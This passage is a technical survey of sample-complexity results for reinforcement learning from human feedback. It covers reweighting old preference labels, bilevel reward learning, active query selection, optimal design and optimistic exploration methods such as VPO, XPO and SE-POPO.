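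The gap between what is proved for numerical rewards and for preferences is wider with offline oracles. Saha and Schapire's sampling distributions cover pairs for finite sets of responses and for linear rewards, but the general bound on the DOEC, its link to the DEC, and the guarantee with few refits have so far been proved only for numerical rewards. Computation is another obstacle. Computing how well even one policy covers another requires searching over pairs of functions in the class, which is impractical for neural networks, so Qin and Zhang use simpler upper bounds where they exist.

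### Reweighting old labels

The bounds above assume realizability, meaning that the reward class contains the true reward function. Without it, drift does harm even with unlimited labels. Suppose the true reward rises with the length of an answer up to 100 words and falls after that, but the reward model can only be linear in length. If the current policy writes answers shorter than 100 words, the best linear fit to them rewards length, and a policy trained on that fit will write past 100 words. If the current policy writes answers longer than 100 words, the best linear fit penalizes length.

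Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this without asking anyone a new question. They refit the reward model to the old comparisons, but weight each one by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair than the reference policy was:

weight = π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) / (π_ref(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x)).

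People's preferences between two given responses don't depend on which policy wrote them, so the probability of a preference cancels out of the weights. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new pairs.

Reweighting makes the fit noisier, because a few comparisons with huge weights can dominate it. The error bound in the paper is proportional to W/√n, where W is the largest weight and n is the number of labels. If both responses in some pair have become ten times as likely, W is at least 100, and the same guarantee takes at least 10,000 times as many labels. This is another case of the coverage problem, since reweighting cannot add information about responses that the old policy almost never wrote.

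In a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units, training with the exact weights came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and a weight of one in a million into 0.986. An additional smoothing step capped the large weights at even lower values.

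Their main task was summarising Reddit posts. A language model with one billion parameters, Pythia 1B, first learned to imitate existing summaries and then generated about 278,000 pairs of new ones. A larger reward model stood in for people. It labelled every pair by choosing the summary it scored higher, with no noise, and later judged the trained policies. Each round consisted of three steps:

1. Refit the reward model to the same labels with the current weights.
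2. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the auxiliary network that predicts rewards during training.
3. Train the policy on 100,000 generated responses with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In one run, ordinary PPO produced summaries that beat the dataset's reference summaries 59.7% of the time. The corrected method reached 68.6% after two rounds, 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Ordinary PPO trained on as many responses as three rounds of the corrected method, so the four- and five-round results also had the benefit of more training. The table compares several models with equal amounts of training. Its first row averages three runs, and the others come from single runs.

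| Task and model | Ordinary method | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The win rate on summaries also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

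It is less clear that the weights caused the gain. In a single-run test of the method's parts, moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full gain of 12 points. Resetting the auxiliary network alone had almost no effect. Neither test refitted the reward model with all weights equal, and a power of 0.001 makes them nearly equal. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, against 64.4% for ordinary PPO. The results show that a developer can get much more out of a fixed set of labels, but they only weakly support drift correction as the reason. They also don't show how many fresh labels the method could replace, because no run collected any.

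### When the reward model determines its own data

Reweighting corrects the reward model after the policy has changed, whereas *Bilevel reinforcement learning* accounts for that change when choosing the reward model. The upper level chooses reward parameters x to minimise the preference loss on pairs from a policy π_x, and the lower level trains π_x to maximise the reward that x defines. A small change in x affects the upper loss directly, by changing the predictions on existing pairs, and indirectly, by changing which pairs the policy produces. The ordinary RLHF loop updates x using only the direct effect.

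Calculating the indirect effect exactly requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for each policy parameter. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training two policies. One maximises the reward alone, and the other also accounts for the upper loss, with a small weight s. The difference between their results, divided by s, approximates the indirect effect. The squared error of this approximation is of order s², but dividing by s magnifies the sampling noise, whose variance becomes about 1/(s²n) with n samples. Reducing both to epsilon requires s² of about epsilon and n of about 1/epsilon². With about 1/epsilon updates of the reward model, the total number of samples is of order epsilon^−3, the first such bound for continuous states and actions.

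Two papers from 2026 reduce this to epsilon^−2, up to logarithms, in different ways. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) start from an exponential formula for the best policy under an entropy bonus, much like the formula for π_r. They differentiate this formula, which avoids dividing by s. Batches of about 1/epsilon are then enough, although an error remains if the policy class cannot represent the exponential policy.

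Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two policies but evaluate them on the same simulated trajectories. Most of the noise cancels in the difference, and the rest shrinks in proportion to s, so dividing by s no longer magnifies it. Their method needs about 1/epsilon² updates, but the batches barely grow as epsilon shrinks. They also drop an assumption, used in both earlier analyses, that rules out policies where training stalls short of the optimum. They show that it can fail even for smooth policies, and rely instead on a strong enough KL penalty.

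For epsilon = 0.01, the count falls from a million to ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. Epsilon is the squared length of the gradient of the upper loss. A small gradient means that the reward parameters have nearly stopped changing, which doesn't guarantee an accurate reward model or a good policy. The counts include all simulated interaction with the environment, with no separate figure for human labels. The last of the three methods uses a fixed number of labels at each update, so its label count is also of order epsilon^−2.

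The upper loss is a doubtful target. Even a perfect reward model has an average log loss of 0.69 on evenly matched pairs and only 0.04 on pairs with a reward gap of 5, because the labels of evenly matched pairs are unpredictable. Following the indirect effect can therefore lower the loss by steering the policy towards pairs with large reward gaps, without making the reward model more accurate.

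## How few comparisons need a human label?

Trying a response takes only computing time, so a learner can try many more responses than it asks people about. This can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed if the reward is simpler than the rest of the task. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) cites an experiment in which an agent learned complex tasks with 100 to 1,000 queries and about a million steps in its environment.

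If the learner asks about every trial, training also has to stop each time for an answer. Fitting the whole reward model before training avoids these interruptions. But Wang and colleagues point out that the developer then needs data that already cover good behaviour, and collecting such data can be as hard as solving the original problem.

Many of the results below concern tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot, where people compare trajectories. A trajectory is everything that happens in one attempt. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and its response.

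### Asking when the reward is in doubt

Wang and colleagues put a preference-to-reward interface between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects a number for every trajectory. The interface stores a confidence set of reward functions and one baseline trajectory. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface runs these steps:

1. Compute the reward gap between the new trajectory and the baseline under every function in the confidence set.
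2. If all these gaps lie within g of one another, return one of them as the reward. Nobody has to answer a question.
3. Otherwise, ask people to compare the trajectory with the baseline m times, and convert the share of votes into a reward gap by inverting the logistic function.
4. Remove the functions that no longer fit the measured gaps, and return the new measurement as the reward.

If d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, at most about d trajectories can trigger questions. The squared errors of up to d measurements must add up to a small total, so each measurement needs m labels, with m of order d / (slope² × g²). Here, slope is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible gap. The total number of labels is of order d² / (slope² × g²), up to logarithmic factors.

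With d = 10 and g = 0.01, and ignoring the slope, this is about 1,000,000 labels, whether the algorithm tries a million trajectories or a billion. People would supply them in about ten batches, each with 100,000 answers to the same question. The proof treats those answers as independent, so they couldn't come from a few annotators who repeat themselves.

The bound can still depend on the number of trials through g, the reward error that the reinforcement learning algorithm tolerates. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm that uses C trials tolerate errors of order 1/C. But with g = 1/C the bound becomes d²C²/slope², which is more than one label per trial. The method therefore saves labels only if the algorithm tolerates larger errors, as many standard ones do.

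Even then, labels may outnumber trajectories. For a task with 100 combinations of state and action, ten steps per trajectory and a slope of 0.2, the leading terms in Wang and colleagues' bounds are 100,000/epsilon² trajectories and 25 million/epsilon² labels. The label count is so high because each combination can have its own unrelated reward. The interface needs fewer labels relative to trajectories when the task is hard to explore but the reward is simple. With 100 steps, a reward class of dimension 10, the same slope and a million candidate functions for predicting future reward, the bounds give about 55 times as many trajectories as labels.

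### Asking when the best response is in doubt

A learner that only has to pick the best response doesn't need to estimate every reward to within g. Suppose the remaining reward functions all score response A higher than response B, by anything from 1 to 5. The learner can then choose A over B even though the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) build an algorithm called AURORA on this idea in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. The learner has K possible responses to each prompt and an online regression oracle. It keeps every function in the class whose predictions on the labelled pairs have a total squared difference from the oracle's of at most b. For a new prompt, it finds the best response under each of these functions. If they all agree, the learner uses that response without asking for a label. With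 high probability, the true function is among those it kept, so the response is the best one and adds no regret.

If the functions disagree about which response is best, the learner draws two of the responses that at least one function ranks first and asks a person to compare them. It draws uniformly until its possible regret reaches about √T, then switches to Saha and Krishnamurthy's sampling rule, which balances exploration against regret.

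The guarantee depends on a gap Δ, the smallest amount by which the best response beats any other response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a difference in reward. When two functions pick different best responses, their predictions must differ by at least Δ on some pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. Ignoring K, b and logarithms, the regret is at most of order min(√T, d/Δ) and the number of queries at most of order min(T, d²/Δ²). The learner doesn't need to know Δ, but the theorem assumes realizability, preferences without cycles and a known link between reward gaps and probabilities.

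The full second term in the query bound is K³b³d²/Δ², and the factors left out, K³b³, are large. With two responses (K = 2), b = 17, d = 10 and Δ = 0.2, the term is about 98 million, compared with 2,500 for d²/Δ² alone. In a run of fewer than 98 million rounds, the theorem guarantees nothing better than one label per round.

### Replacing the target accuracy with a gap

Kong and Yang prove a bound that assumes a gap, for a simpler kind of feedback in which annotators judge a single action as good or bad instead of comparing two. The true reward is 1 if an annotator is more likely than not to call the action good, and 0 otherwise. The gap assumption is that, for every action, the probability of a "good" verdict differs from 1/2 by more than Δ. With Δ = 0.2, annotators are right more than 70% of the time.

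The learner first explores without any labels and stores what it finds in a pool. It then picks items from the pool one at a time, each time choosing the item with the largest disagreement among functions that nearly agree on the earlier picks. The picks don't depend on the labels, so people can label them all in one batch. The disagreements on the first n picks add up to at most about d√n, where d now stands for the larger of two measures of the class's complexity, one of them the eluder dimension. The largest remaining disagreement never increases, so after n picks it is at most about d/√n. Once n reaches d²/Δ², the disagreement is below Δ for every item in the pool, and the fitted probabilities all fall on the correct side of 1/2.

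At that point the learned rewards in the pool are exactly right. A smaller epsilon requires more exploration but no more labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a complexity of 10 and a gap of 0.2 require 100/0.04 = 2,500 labels. A rule that needs d²/epsilon² labels, like the preference-to-reward interface with g equal to epsilon, would need 1,000,000 at epsilon = 0.01. For a task with several steps, Kong and Yang's count applies to each step.

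The advantage disappears if the gap Δ is as small as epsilon. At Δ = 0.01 both rules need 1,000,000 labels, and at Δ = 0.001 the rule based on the gap needs 100 million. Kong and Yang argue that people who give nearly random answers can't help much. But a single close case makes Δ small, even if people judge everything else reliably.

The main algorithm also takes Δ as an input, though the paper describes an extension for an unknown gap. A developer who assumes Δ = 0.2 when some actions have a gap of 0.05 may stop too early and get those actions wrong. With rewards of 0 and 1, each mistake loses a full unit of reward, even when people had only a slight preference. In a small simulation with a fixed number of labels, the average error of the learned policy rose from 0.005 at Δ = 0.1 to 0.05 at Δ = 0.02. With active selection of items, the learner reached an error of 0.02 after about 70 labels,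 compared with about 200 without it.

Close cases are common in language. If a shortlist contains two paraphrases of the best answer, the gap between their rewards is close to zero. AURORA may then keep requesting labels to determine which paraphrase is better, although the choice hardly matters. Sekhari and colleagues prove a version of their bound for problems where some prompts have small gaps. If n prompts have gaps below a chosen threshold, the query bound gains a term of bn²/K. With K = 2, b = 17 and 100,000 rounds, about 110 such prompts make this term larger than the number of rounds.

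### Accepting a small loss to save labels

A learner can avoid requesting labels for near ties by ignoring disagreements between reward models that fall below a threshold w. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) does this without the usually impractical step of searching a confidence set. For rewards linear in known features, the learner fits the reward model by maximum likelihood and places a normal distribution around the fit, wider in directions where the labels carry less information. It asks for a label if two reward models drawn at random from this distribution differ by more than w, on average, in their estimates of the reward gap between the two trajectories.

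Suppose three equally likely reward models put the reward gap between two responses at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Two random draws from these differ by 0.09 on average, so with w = 0.2 the learner doesn't request a label. If the models put the gap at 1, 3 and 5, the average difference is 1.8 and the learner requests one. AURORA would skip this second comparison because all three models score the same response higher. That suits a learner that always uses the best response, but a KL-regularised policy also depends on the size of the gap. With eta = 1, the reward multiplies the better response's odds by 2.7 if the gap is 1 and by 148 if it is 5.

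A higher threshold saves labels and adds regret. Wu and Sun set w = T^(−a), with a between 0 and 1/2, and prove that regret grows like T^(1−a) and the number of queries like T^(2a). For a million rounds, ignoring every factor except T, the trade looks like this:

| a | Threshold w | Regret | Regret per round | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
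| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many labels, and no method can improve on this tradeoff in general. Sekhari and colleagues proved that any learner that guarantees regret of order T^(1−a) needs on the order of T^(2a) queries on some problem. A learner with the best possible √T regret must therefore query in a constant fraction of rounds on some problems. The gaps in these hard problems shrink as T grows, so the result doesn't contradict the much smaller query counts for problems with large gaps.

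The other factors are again too large to use for planning a budget. With ten features (d = 10), the label count contains a factor of d⁴, which is 10,000, and the regret bound has a separate term of d^(17/2), or about 316 million. Wu and Sun say the dependence on d may be loose.

For nonlinear rewards, the method instead draws reward models from a Bayesian posterior. Its guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the prior, so it assumes the developer has chosen the right prior. In practice, a developer could approximate the draws by training several reward models on resampled labels and measuring how much they disagree, but the theorem does not cover that approximation.

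### Starting from labels already held

Developers often have old comparisons from an earlier model or a public dataset. Reusing them requires no new labeling, and they may already provide much of the information an online learner would get from its queries.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, combine the two sources. In each round, their learner gets one new label and updates the policy on all the new comparisons plus a random sample of the old ones, using DPO with an exploration bonus. For rewards linear in d features, the old comparisons measure some directions of the feature space well and others poorly. If d_hyb is the number of poorly measured directions, the final policy's shortfall after T new labels is of order

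R_max × exp(2R_max) × √(d × d_hyb / T),

up to logarithms. The old data need not contain any of the best policy's responses, because comparisons of bad responses can also measure useful directions. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the best regularised policy, and a limit on how far any policy's probabilities can depart from the reference policy's.

With 100 features, ten of them poorly measured, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 takes about 100,000 new labels, ignoring factors that depend on R_max. Bose and colleagues prove lower bounds on the shortfall of order √(d²/T) for purely online learning and √(d²/n) for purely offline learning with n labels. On the hardest problems, either approach alone would need about 1,000,000 labels to reach the same shortfall.

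They conclude that the hybrid method provably beats both, but their comparison treats R_max as a constant. The lower bounds omit the factor R_max × exp(2R_max), which multiplies the hybrid method's label count by about 55 even when R_max is 1. On these formulas, the hybrid guarantee falls below the lower bounds only when fewer than about one direction in 55 is poorly measured. The offline lower bound also assumes an unfavourable dataset, and a developer may have a better one.

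Bose and colleagues simulated a problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features, and gave the hybrid learner 500 old comparisons. Offline methods did poorly with the same 500, but the hybrid learner ended with a smaller shortfall than the online methods at the same total number of labels, counting the old ones. Here the old comparisons were worth at least as much as new ones, although the simulation is far simpler than a language model.

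### Choosing every query in advance

The adaptive rules need people on call during training. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all the trajectories before anyone labels them. Their method, REGIME, has four stages:

1. Explore without rewards to learn how the environment responds to actions.
2. Choose pairs of policies one after another, each time taking the pair whose average features differ most in directions that the earlier pairs cover poorly. Run each pair to get two trajectories.
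3. Have people compare the two trajectories in every pair, all in one batch.
4. Fit a linear reward model by maximum likelihood and compute the best policy for it.

The number of labels is of order d² / (slope² × epsilon²), ignoring factors for the length of the task and the size of the features, and doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. With 100 states, ten actions, ten reward features, an R_max of 1 and epsilon = 0.1, the bounds give about 100 million pairs of trajectories but only 260,000 labels. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues has the same bound on trajectories but requires a label for every pair, so it needs about 100 million labels. The developer can also reuse REGIME's trajectories for a different reward function, because REGIME selects them without using any reward.

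This saving is smaller for language models. Writing a token just adds it to the text, so the environment's response is already known and there is no long exploration stage in which to save labels. Stage 2 is also hard to carry out. Wu and Sun note that standard planning methods cannot find the pair of policies that differ most in this sense, even in small environments.

The squared slope remains a problem for long tasks with large total rewards. Zhan and colleagues analyse a variant in which people compare two actions at a single step, judging how well each would turn out if the best policy took over afterwards. The slope then depends on the most that one action can change the outcome. If the total reward can reach 5 but one action changes it by at most 1, the factor 1/slope² falls from about 22,600 to 26. But the annotators have to know what the best policy would do next.

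When the prompts and responses already exist, choosing the queries is a classical statistics problem called optimal design. A design assigns each available pair a share of the queries. Its information matrix M is the resulting data covariance, the sum of share × z zᵀ over all pairs, where z is again a pair's feature difference. A D-optimal design chooses the shares that maximise the determinant of M. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this design also minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z over all pairs, and that this minimum is exactly d when the pairs span all d directions. Since zᵀM⁻¹z/n measures the uncertainty about a pair's reward gap after n labels, the design makes the largest uncertainty for any pair as small as possible.

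*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions where people rank several answers. For lists of fixed length, the largest squared error over all questions is at most of order (d² + d log(1/delta))/n. The design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, or 5,050 for d = 100 features, however many are available.

Selecting questions at random can be much worse than using the D-optimal design. In a simplified version of their example, 1,999 of 2,000 questions give information about one feature and only the last gives information about another. The last question is selected once in 2,000 queries under uniform sampling, but half the time under the D-optimal design. With simulated answers to questions from two real preference datasets, their method needed about 30% as many queries as the nearest alternative to rank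 answers equally well. They don't prove a matching lower bound, so we don't know how close the method is to the best possible.

Computing a design is a convex problem if the shares can be any fractions, but the number of possible questions can be huge. For example, there are almost four million ways to choose four answers out of 100. At each step, the method in *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) takes a random sample of these subsets and shifts some of the design's weight to the most informative one. If the developer has a fixed budget and needs whole numbers of queries, finding the exact optimum is a hard combinatorial problem, but *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a property of the log-determinant still allows an efficient approximation.

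The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, so lopsided comparisons carry less. A design fixed in advance can't allow for this because p is unknown before anyone answers. Mukherjee and colleagues replace p(1 − p) with a lower bound that is the same for every pair. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) instead applies the classical criterion to the last layer of a reward model, so the selected pairs must differ in their features without being so unequal that the answer is obvious. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for questions with two answers.

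*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives an adaptive algorithm, based on experimental design, and bounds the number of labels it needs according to the difficulty of the particular problem instead of the worst case. For logistic preferences with bounded reward gaps, the bound's main term is within a constant factor of a lower bound, although the constant depends on how large the gaps can be. Experiments also suggest that choosing which comparisons to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report matching or improving on the results of fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

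Annotators differ in reliability, so the value of a comparison depends on who answers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, describes designs that choose the annotator and the comparison together. According to the survey, nobody has fully studied how well the usual approximations to the information matrix work for deep networks.

Most of these designs aim for an accurate reward model, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes. A D-optimal design uses labels to measure every direction in the feature space, including those that distinguish only between responses the trained policy will never give. A developer who cares about the final policy could skip those directions, but would need to know which they are.

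## Which pairs should be compared?

A learner that only needs a good final policy can use its labels on the responses that might be best and leave the others poorly measured. The standard way to find these responses is optimism, which means favouring those whose reward could still be high given the labels so far. The learner then either finds a good response or gets new labels that correct its overestimate, and it turns to other responses.

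Plain sampling has no such preference. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that it can fail even with two possible responses. If the reference policy almost never writes the better response, online DPO can, with constant probability, stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for exp(1/(8 × beta))/2 rounds. That is about 260 rounds at beta = 0.02 and 134,000 at beta = 0.01.

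When rewards are linear in known features, a learner can be optimistic by adding an error bar to each estimate. Reliable error bars are very hard to compute for a large neural network, so in May 2024 three groups independently proposed putting the optimism into the training loss.

### Optimism as a term in the loss

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), choose the reward function r that minimises

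(negative log-likelihood of the labels under r) − alpha × J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The last term is the exploration bonus, and alpha sets its strength. If two reward functions fit the labels equally well, the learner picks the one that promises more.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how any pair compares, so the bonus could grow without limit. VPO therefore requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, to be zero. The bonus then measures how much the best policy's average reward could exceed that of π_cal.

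This bonus looks expensive to compute, but it simplifies. The formula for the optimal policy π_r implies that r(x, y) − beta × log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) equals beta × log Z(x) for every response y. J*(r) is the average of this quantity over the responses of π_r. Because it is the same for every response to a prompt, we can average it over the responses of π_cal instead, where the average reward is zero. This leaves

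J*(r) = −beta × average of log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y from π_cal.

In DPO the policy serves as the reward model, so VPO only has to add a bonus term to the DPO loss. This term lowers the probability of responses sampled from π_cal, which leaves more probability for others. The labels limit this effect because, in the theorems, the bonus has a total weight of order √T, while the likelihood sums over T labels and eventually dominates.

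The other two methods, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) and Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), add nearly the same term, with the reference policy as π_cal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, arrive at it by adding alpha times the highest reward of any response to the reward-fitting objective, then subtracting the reference policy's average reward and including the KL penalty. The three methods differ more in the pairs they compare:

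- VPO draws both responses from the current policy.
- XPO draws one from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
- SELM, in its experiments, generates one new response to each prompt. A small ranking model orders it together with two responses from an existing dataset, and the best and worst of the three become the training pair. The theorem for SELM covers a different version that is closer to XPO.

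VPO's regret bound, for rewards linear in d features, grows like exp(2C + C/beta) × √(dT), where C limits the length of the weight vector. With C = 1 and beta = 0.1, the exponential is about 163,000. XPO's bound on the final shortfall is of order

exp(2R_max) × √(C_cov × log N / T),

leaving out logarithms in T and a factor that is roughly linear in R_max. Here N is the number of candidate policies and C_cov is the coverability coefficient. It has no exponential in 1/beta, which is its main advantage over online DPO. But the label count contains the square of exp(2R_max), which is 55 at R_max = 1 and 485 million at R_max = 5. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as beta shrinks.

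### Comparing two poor responses

Li and Yan prove that VPO's exponential is not just a product of loose analysis. Their first example has no prompts and three responses. One response, G, has a reward of 1, and the other two, P and Q, have a reward of 0. The reference policy and the first policy are uniform, and the calibration policy gives G more than half of its probability. VPO can then get stuck as follows:

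1. In the first round, the learner draws two responses. With probability (2/3)², or 4/9, neither is G.
2. The label can only give information about the gap between P and Q, so it places no limit on how G compares with them.
3. The bonus therefore settles G's estimate. It favours the reward function under which some policy would beat π_cal by the most. Since π_cal mostly chooses G, that function gives G a reward of 0 and gives P or Q the maximum, R_max.
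4. The next policy gives G a probability of at most 1/(2 + exp(R_max/beta)). The learner almost certainly draws only P and Q again, and the process repeats from step 2.

Being optimistic about P and Q relative to G means being pessimistic about G. The bonus correctly reflects uncertainty about the gap between G and the others, but comparing P with Q can never reduce that uncertainty.

With R_max = 1 and beta = 0.1, exp(R_max/beta) is about 22,000, so the learner picks G in fewer than one in 22,000 draws. It makes about 22,000 draws over exp(R_max/beta)/2 rounds, or about 11,000, and has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of never picking G. Multiplying by the 4/9 from the first round gives 16%. Li and Yan prove that, with at least this probability, every policy after the first stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for all 11,000 rounds. The theorem holds for any alpha whenever R_max/beta is at least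 3.

The actual loss here is larger. The best policy reaches J = 0.89, while a policy that writes only P and Q gets at most −0.04, a shortfall of at least 0.93. At beta = 0.02, within the range used in practice, the 11,000 rounds become 2.6 × 10²¹.

The example depends on a calibration policy that already favours the best response, so it doesn't show that VPO fails under every choice of π_cal. But Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when beta is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well.

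### A partner that always loses

One fix is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the calibration policy, because the bonus treats the gap between them as uncertain. XPO does this, using the reference policy as the calibration policy. Li and Yan's second example shows how this can fail when the reference policy is poor.

Response A has a reward of R_max, B has R_max − 2 and C has 0. The reference policy writes A and B with probability 1/κ each and otherwise writes C, where κ is large. The learner therefore almost always compares its response with C, and both A and B almost always win. With R_max = 10, C beats A about once in 22,000 comparisons and B about once in 3,000. Until C wins a comparison, the labels contain no evidence that A is better than B. During that time, the bonus raises both reward estimates to R_max, and the learner's policy writes A and B equally often.

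For any beta up to 1, with probability at least 1/64, every policy after the first stays at least 0.01 below the optimum for min(κ, exp(R_max)/2) rounds. With R_max = 10 and a large enough κ, that is again about 11,000 rounds. For small beta, the bound of 0.01 is much smaller than the actual gap. At beta = 0.1, a policy that splits evenly between A and B falls 0.93 below the optimum, because the best policy almost always writes A. In a direct comparison, people would choose A over B 88% of the time, so a dozen labels would usually be enough to show that A is better.

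This shows that some exponential dependence on R_max is unavoidable with a fixed, weak partner. The result is consistent with XPO's theorem, whose bound already contains exp(2R_max).

### Comparing the current policy with the previous one

Li and Yan's remedy is to let the calibration policy change during training. In round t their algorithm runs these steps:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy, π_{t−1}, and one from the current policy, π_t, and ask a person to compare them.
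2. Refit the reward function with the bonus, using π_t as the calibration policy.
3. Compute the next policy, π_{t+1}, from the new reward function.

The bonus steers π_{t+1} towards responses that might be much better than those of π_t. The next query compares a response from π_{t+1} with one from π_t, so the label gives evidence about the possible improvement that the bonus favoured.

In the first example, suppose the current policy writes only P and Q. The reward function under which another policy would beat this one by the most now gives G the maximum reward, so the next policy writes G. People compare G with P or Q and prefer G 73% of the time. In the second example, the learner compares A and B directly once the policy has stopped writing C.

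The regret is at most of order

(τ + κ^beta × T^((beta+1)/(beta+2))) × a polynomial in A, R_max and log T,

where A is now the number of responses. The constants κ and τ describe how well the reference policy agrees with people: if people prefer one response to another by odds of at least τ, the reference policy must give it at least 1/κ of the other's probability. The exponent of T is close to 1/2 for a small beta, 0.52 at beta = 0.1 and 2/3 at beta = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that no method can remove the exponential factors without accepting slower progress in T.

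This bound covers a multi-armed bandit, a fixed list of responses with separate rewards and no prompts. What the learner finds out about one response doesn't carry over to other responses or to other prompts. The bound can also be large even though it is polynomial. When beta is zero, the regret is of order (A^1.5 × R_max^1.5 + A² × R_max) × √T. For 16 responses and R_max = 5, the factor in front of √T is about 2,000, so reducing the average regret to 0.1 would take 400 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

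### Replacing the partner a few times

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, in a setting with prompts, the number of queries need not grow exponentially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues had called this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. SE-POPO, the algorithm that avoids it, changes both the exploration bonus and the response that each new response is compared with.

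To bound the error in the reward, the older analyses divide the error in the preference probability by the slope of the logistic function, which produces the exponential. SE-POPO's bonus instead favours reward functions under which the best policy would have a high win rate against a fixed partner policy, called the sampler. Labels measure win rates directly, so this stage needs no division. A subroutine called POPO runs T rounds with this bonus, each time comparing a response from the current policy with one from the sampler. Its total shortfall in win rate is of order √(dT log N), apart from logarithms and a term due to the KL penalty.

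When the sampler is weak, a small shortfall in win rate against it can correspond to a large shortfall in reward. But if a response's reward is at most 1 above the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win rate. SE-POPO therefore starts with the reference policy as the sampler, runs POPO, makes the resulting policy the new sampler, and repeats this for about R_max intervals.

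To see how the improvement accumulates, suppose the sampler always gives an answer whose reward is 5 below the best answer's, so the best answer beats it 99.3% of the time. If POPO finds an answer whose win rate against the sampler is within 10 percentage points of that, it wins at least 89.3% of the time, and its reward is at least 2.1 higher than the sampler's. With this answer as the new sampler, the gap to the best answer is at most 2.9. The next two intervals, at the same precision, reduce this bound to 1.2 and then 0.5.

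Getting within 0.5 of the best answer with the original sampler would require distinguishing a 98.9% win rate from a 99.3% win rate. That takes about 24 times the precision, and so more than 500 times as many labels per interval.

SE-POPO finds a policy within epsilon of the optimum after about

d × R_max⁷ × log(N/delta) / epsilon²

labels, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and N the number of reward functions. At R_max = 5 the seventh power is about 78,000, compared with the factor of 485 million in XPO's count.

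However, the two bounds measure slightly different things. SE-POPO's shortfall leaves out the KL penalty, and the theorem requires beta to shrink faster than 1/√T, so the penalty almost disappears. The main theorem also assumes that the win probability is linear in known features of the pair. Rewards that are linear in known features don't generally satisfy this assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model passes the difference between two rewards through the logistic function. An extension replaces the linear assumption with a general measure of complexity.

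### Rare responses and uncertain responses

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (GEB; Li, Oh and Li, 2025) later argued that adding the bonus J*(r) to the training objective has no effect. DPO represents the reward as beta × log(π/π_ref). With this reward, Z(x) is the average of π/π_ref over the reference policy's responses, which equals the sum of the probabilities under π, or 1. J*(r) is the average of beta × log Z(x), so it is zero for every policy and cannot change which one the learner picks.

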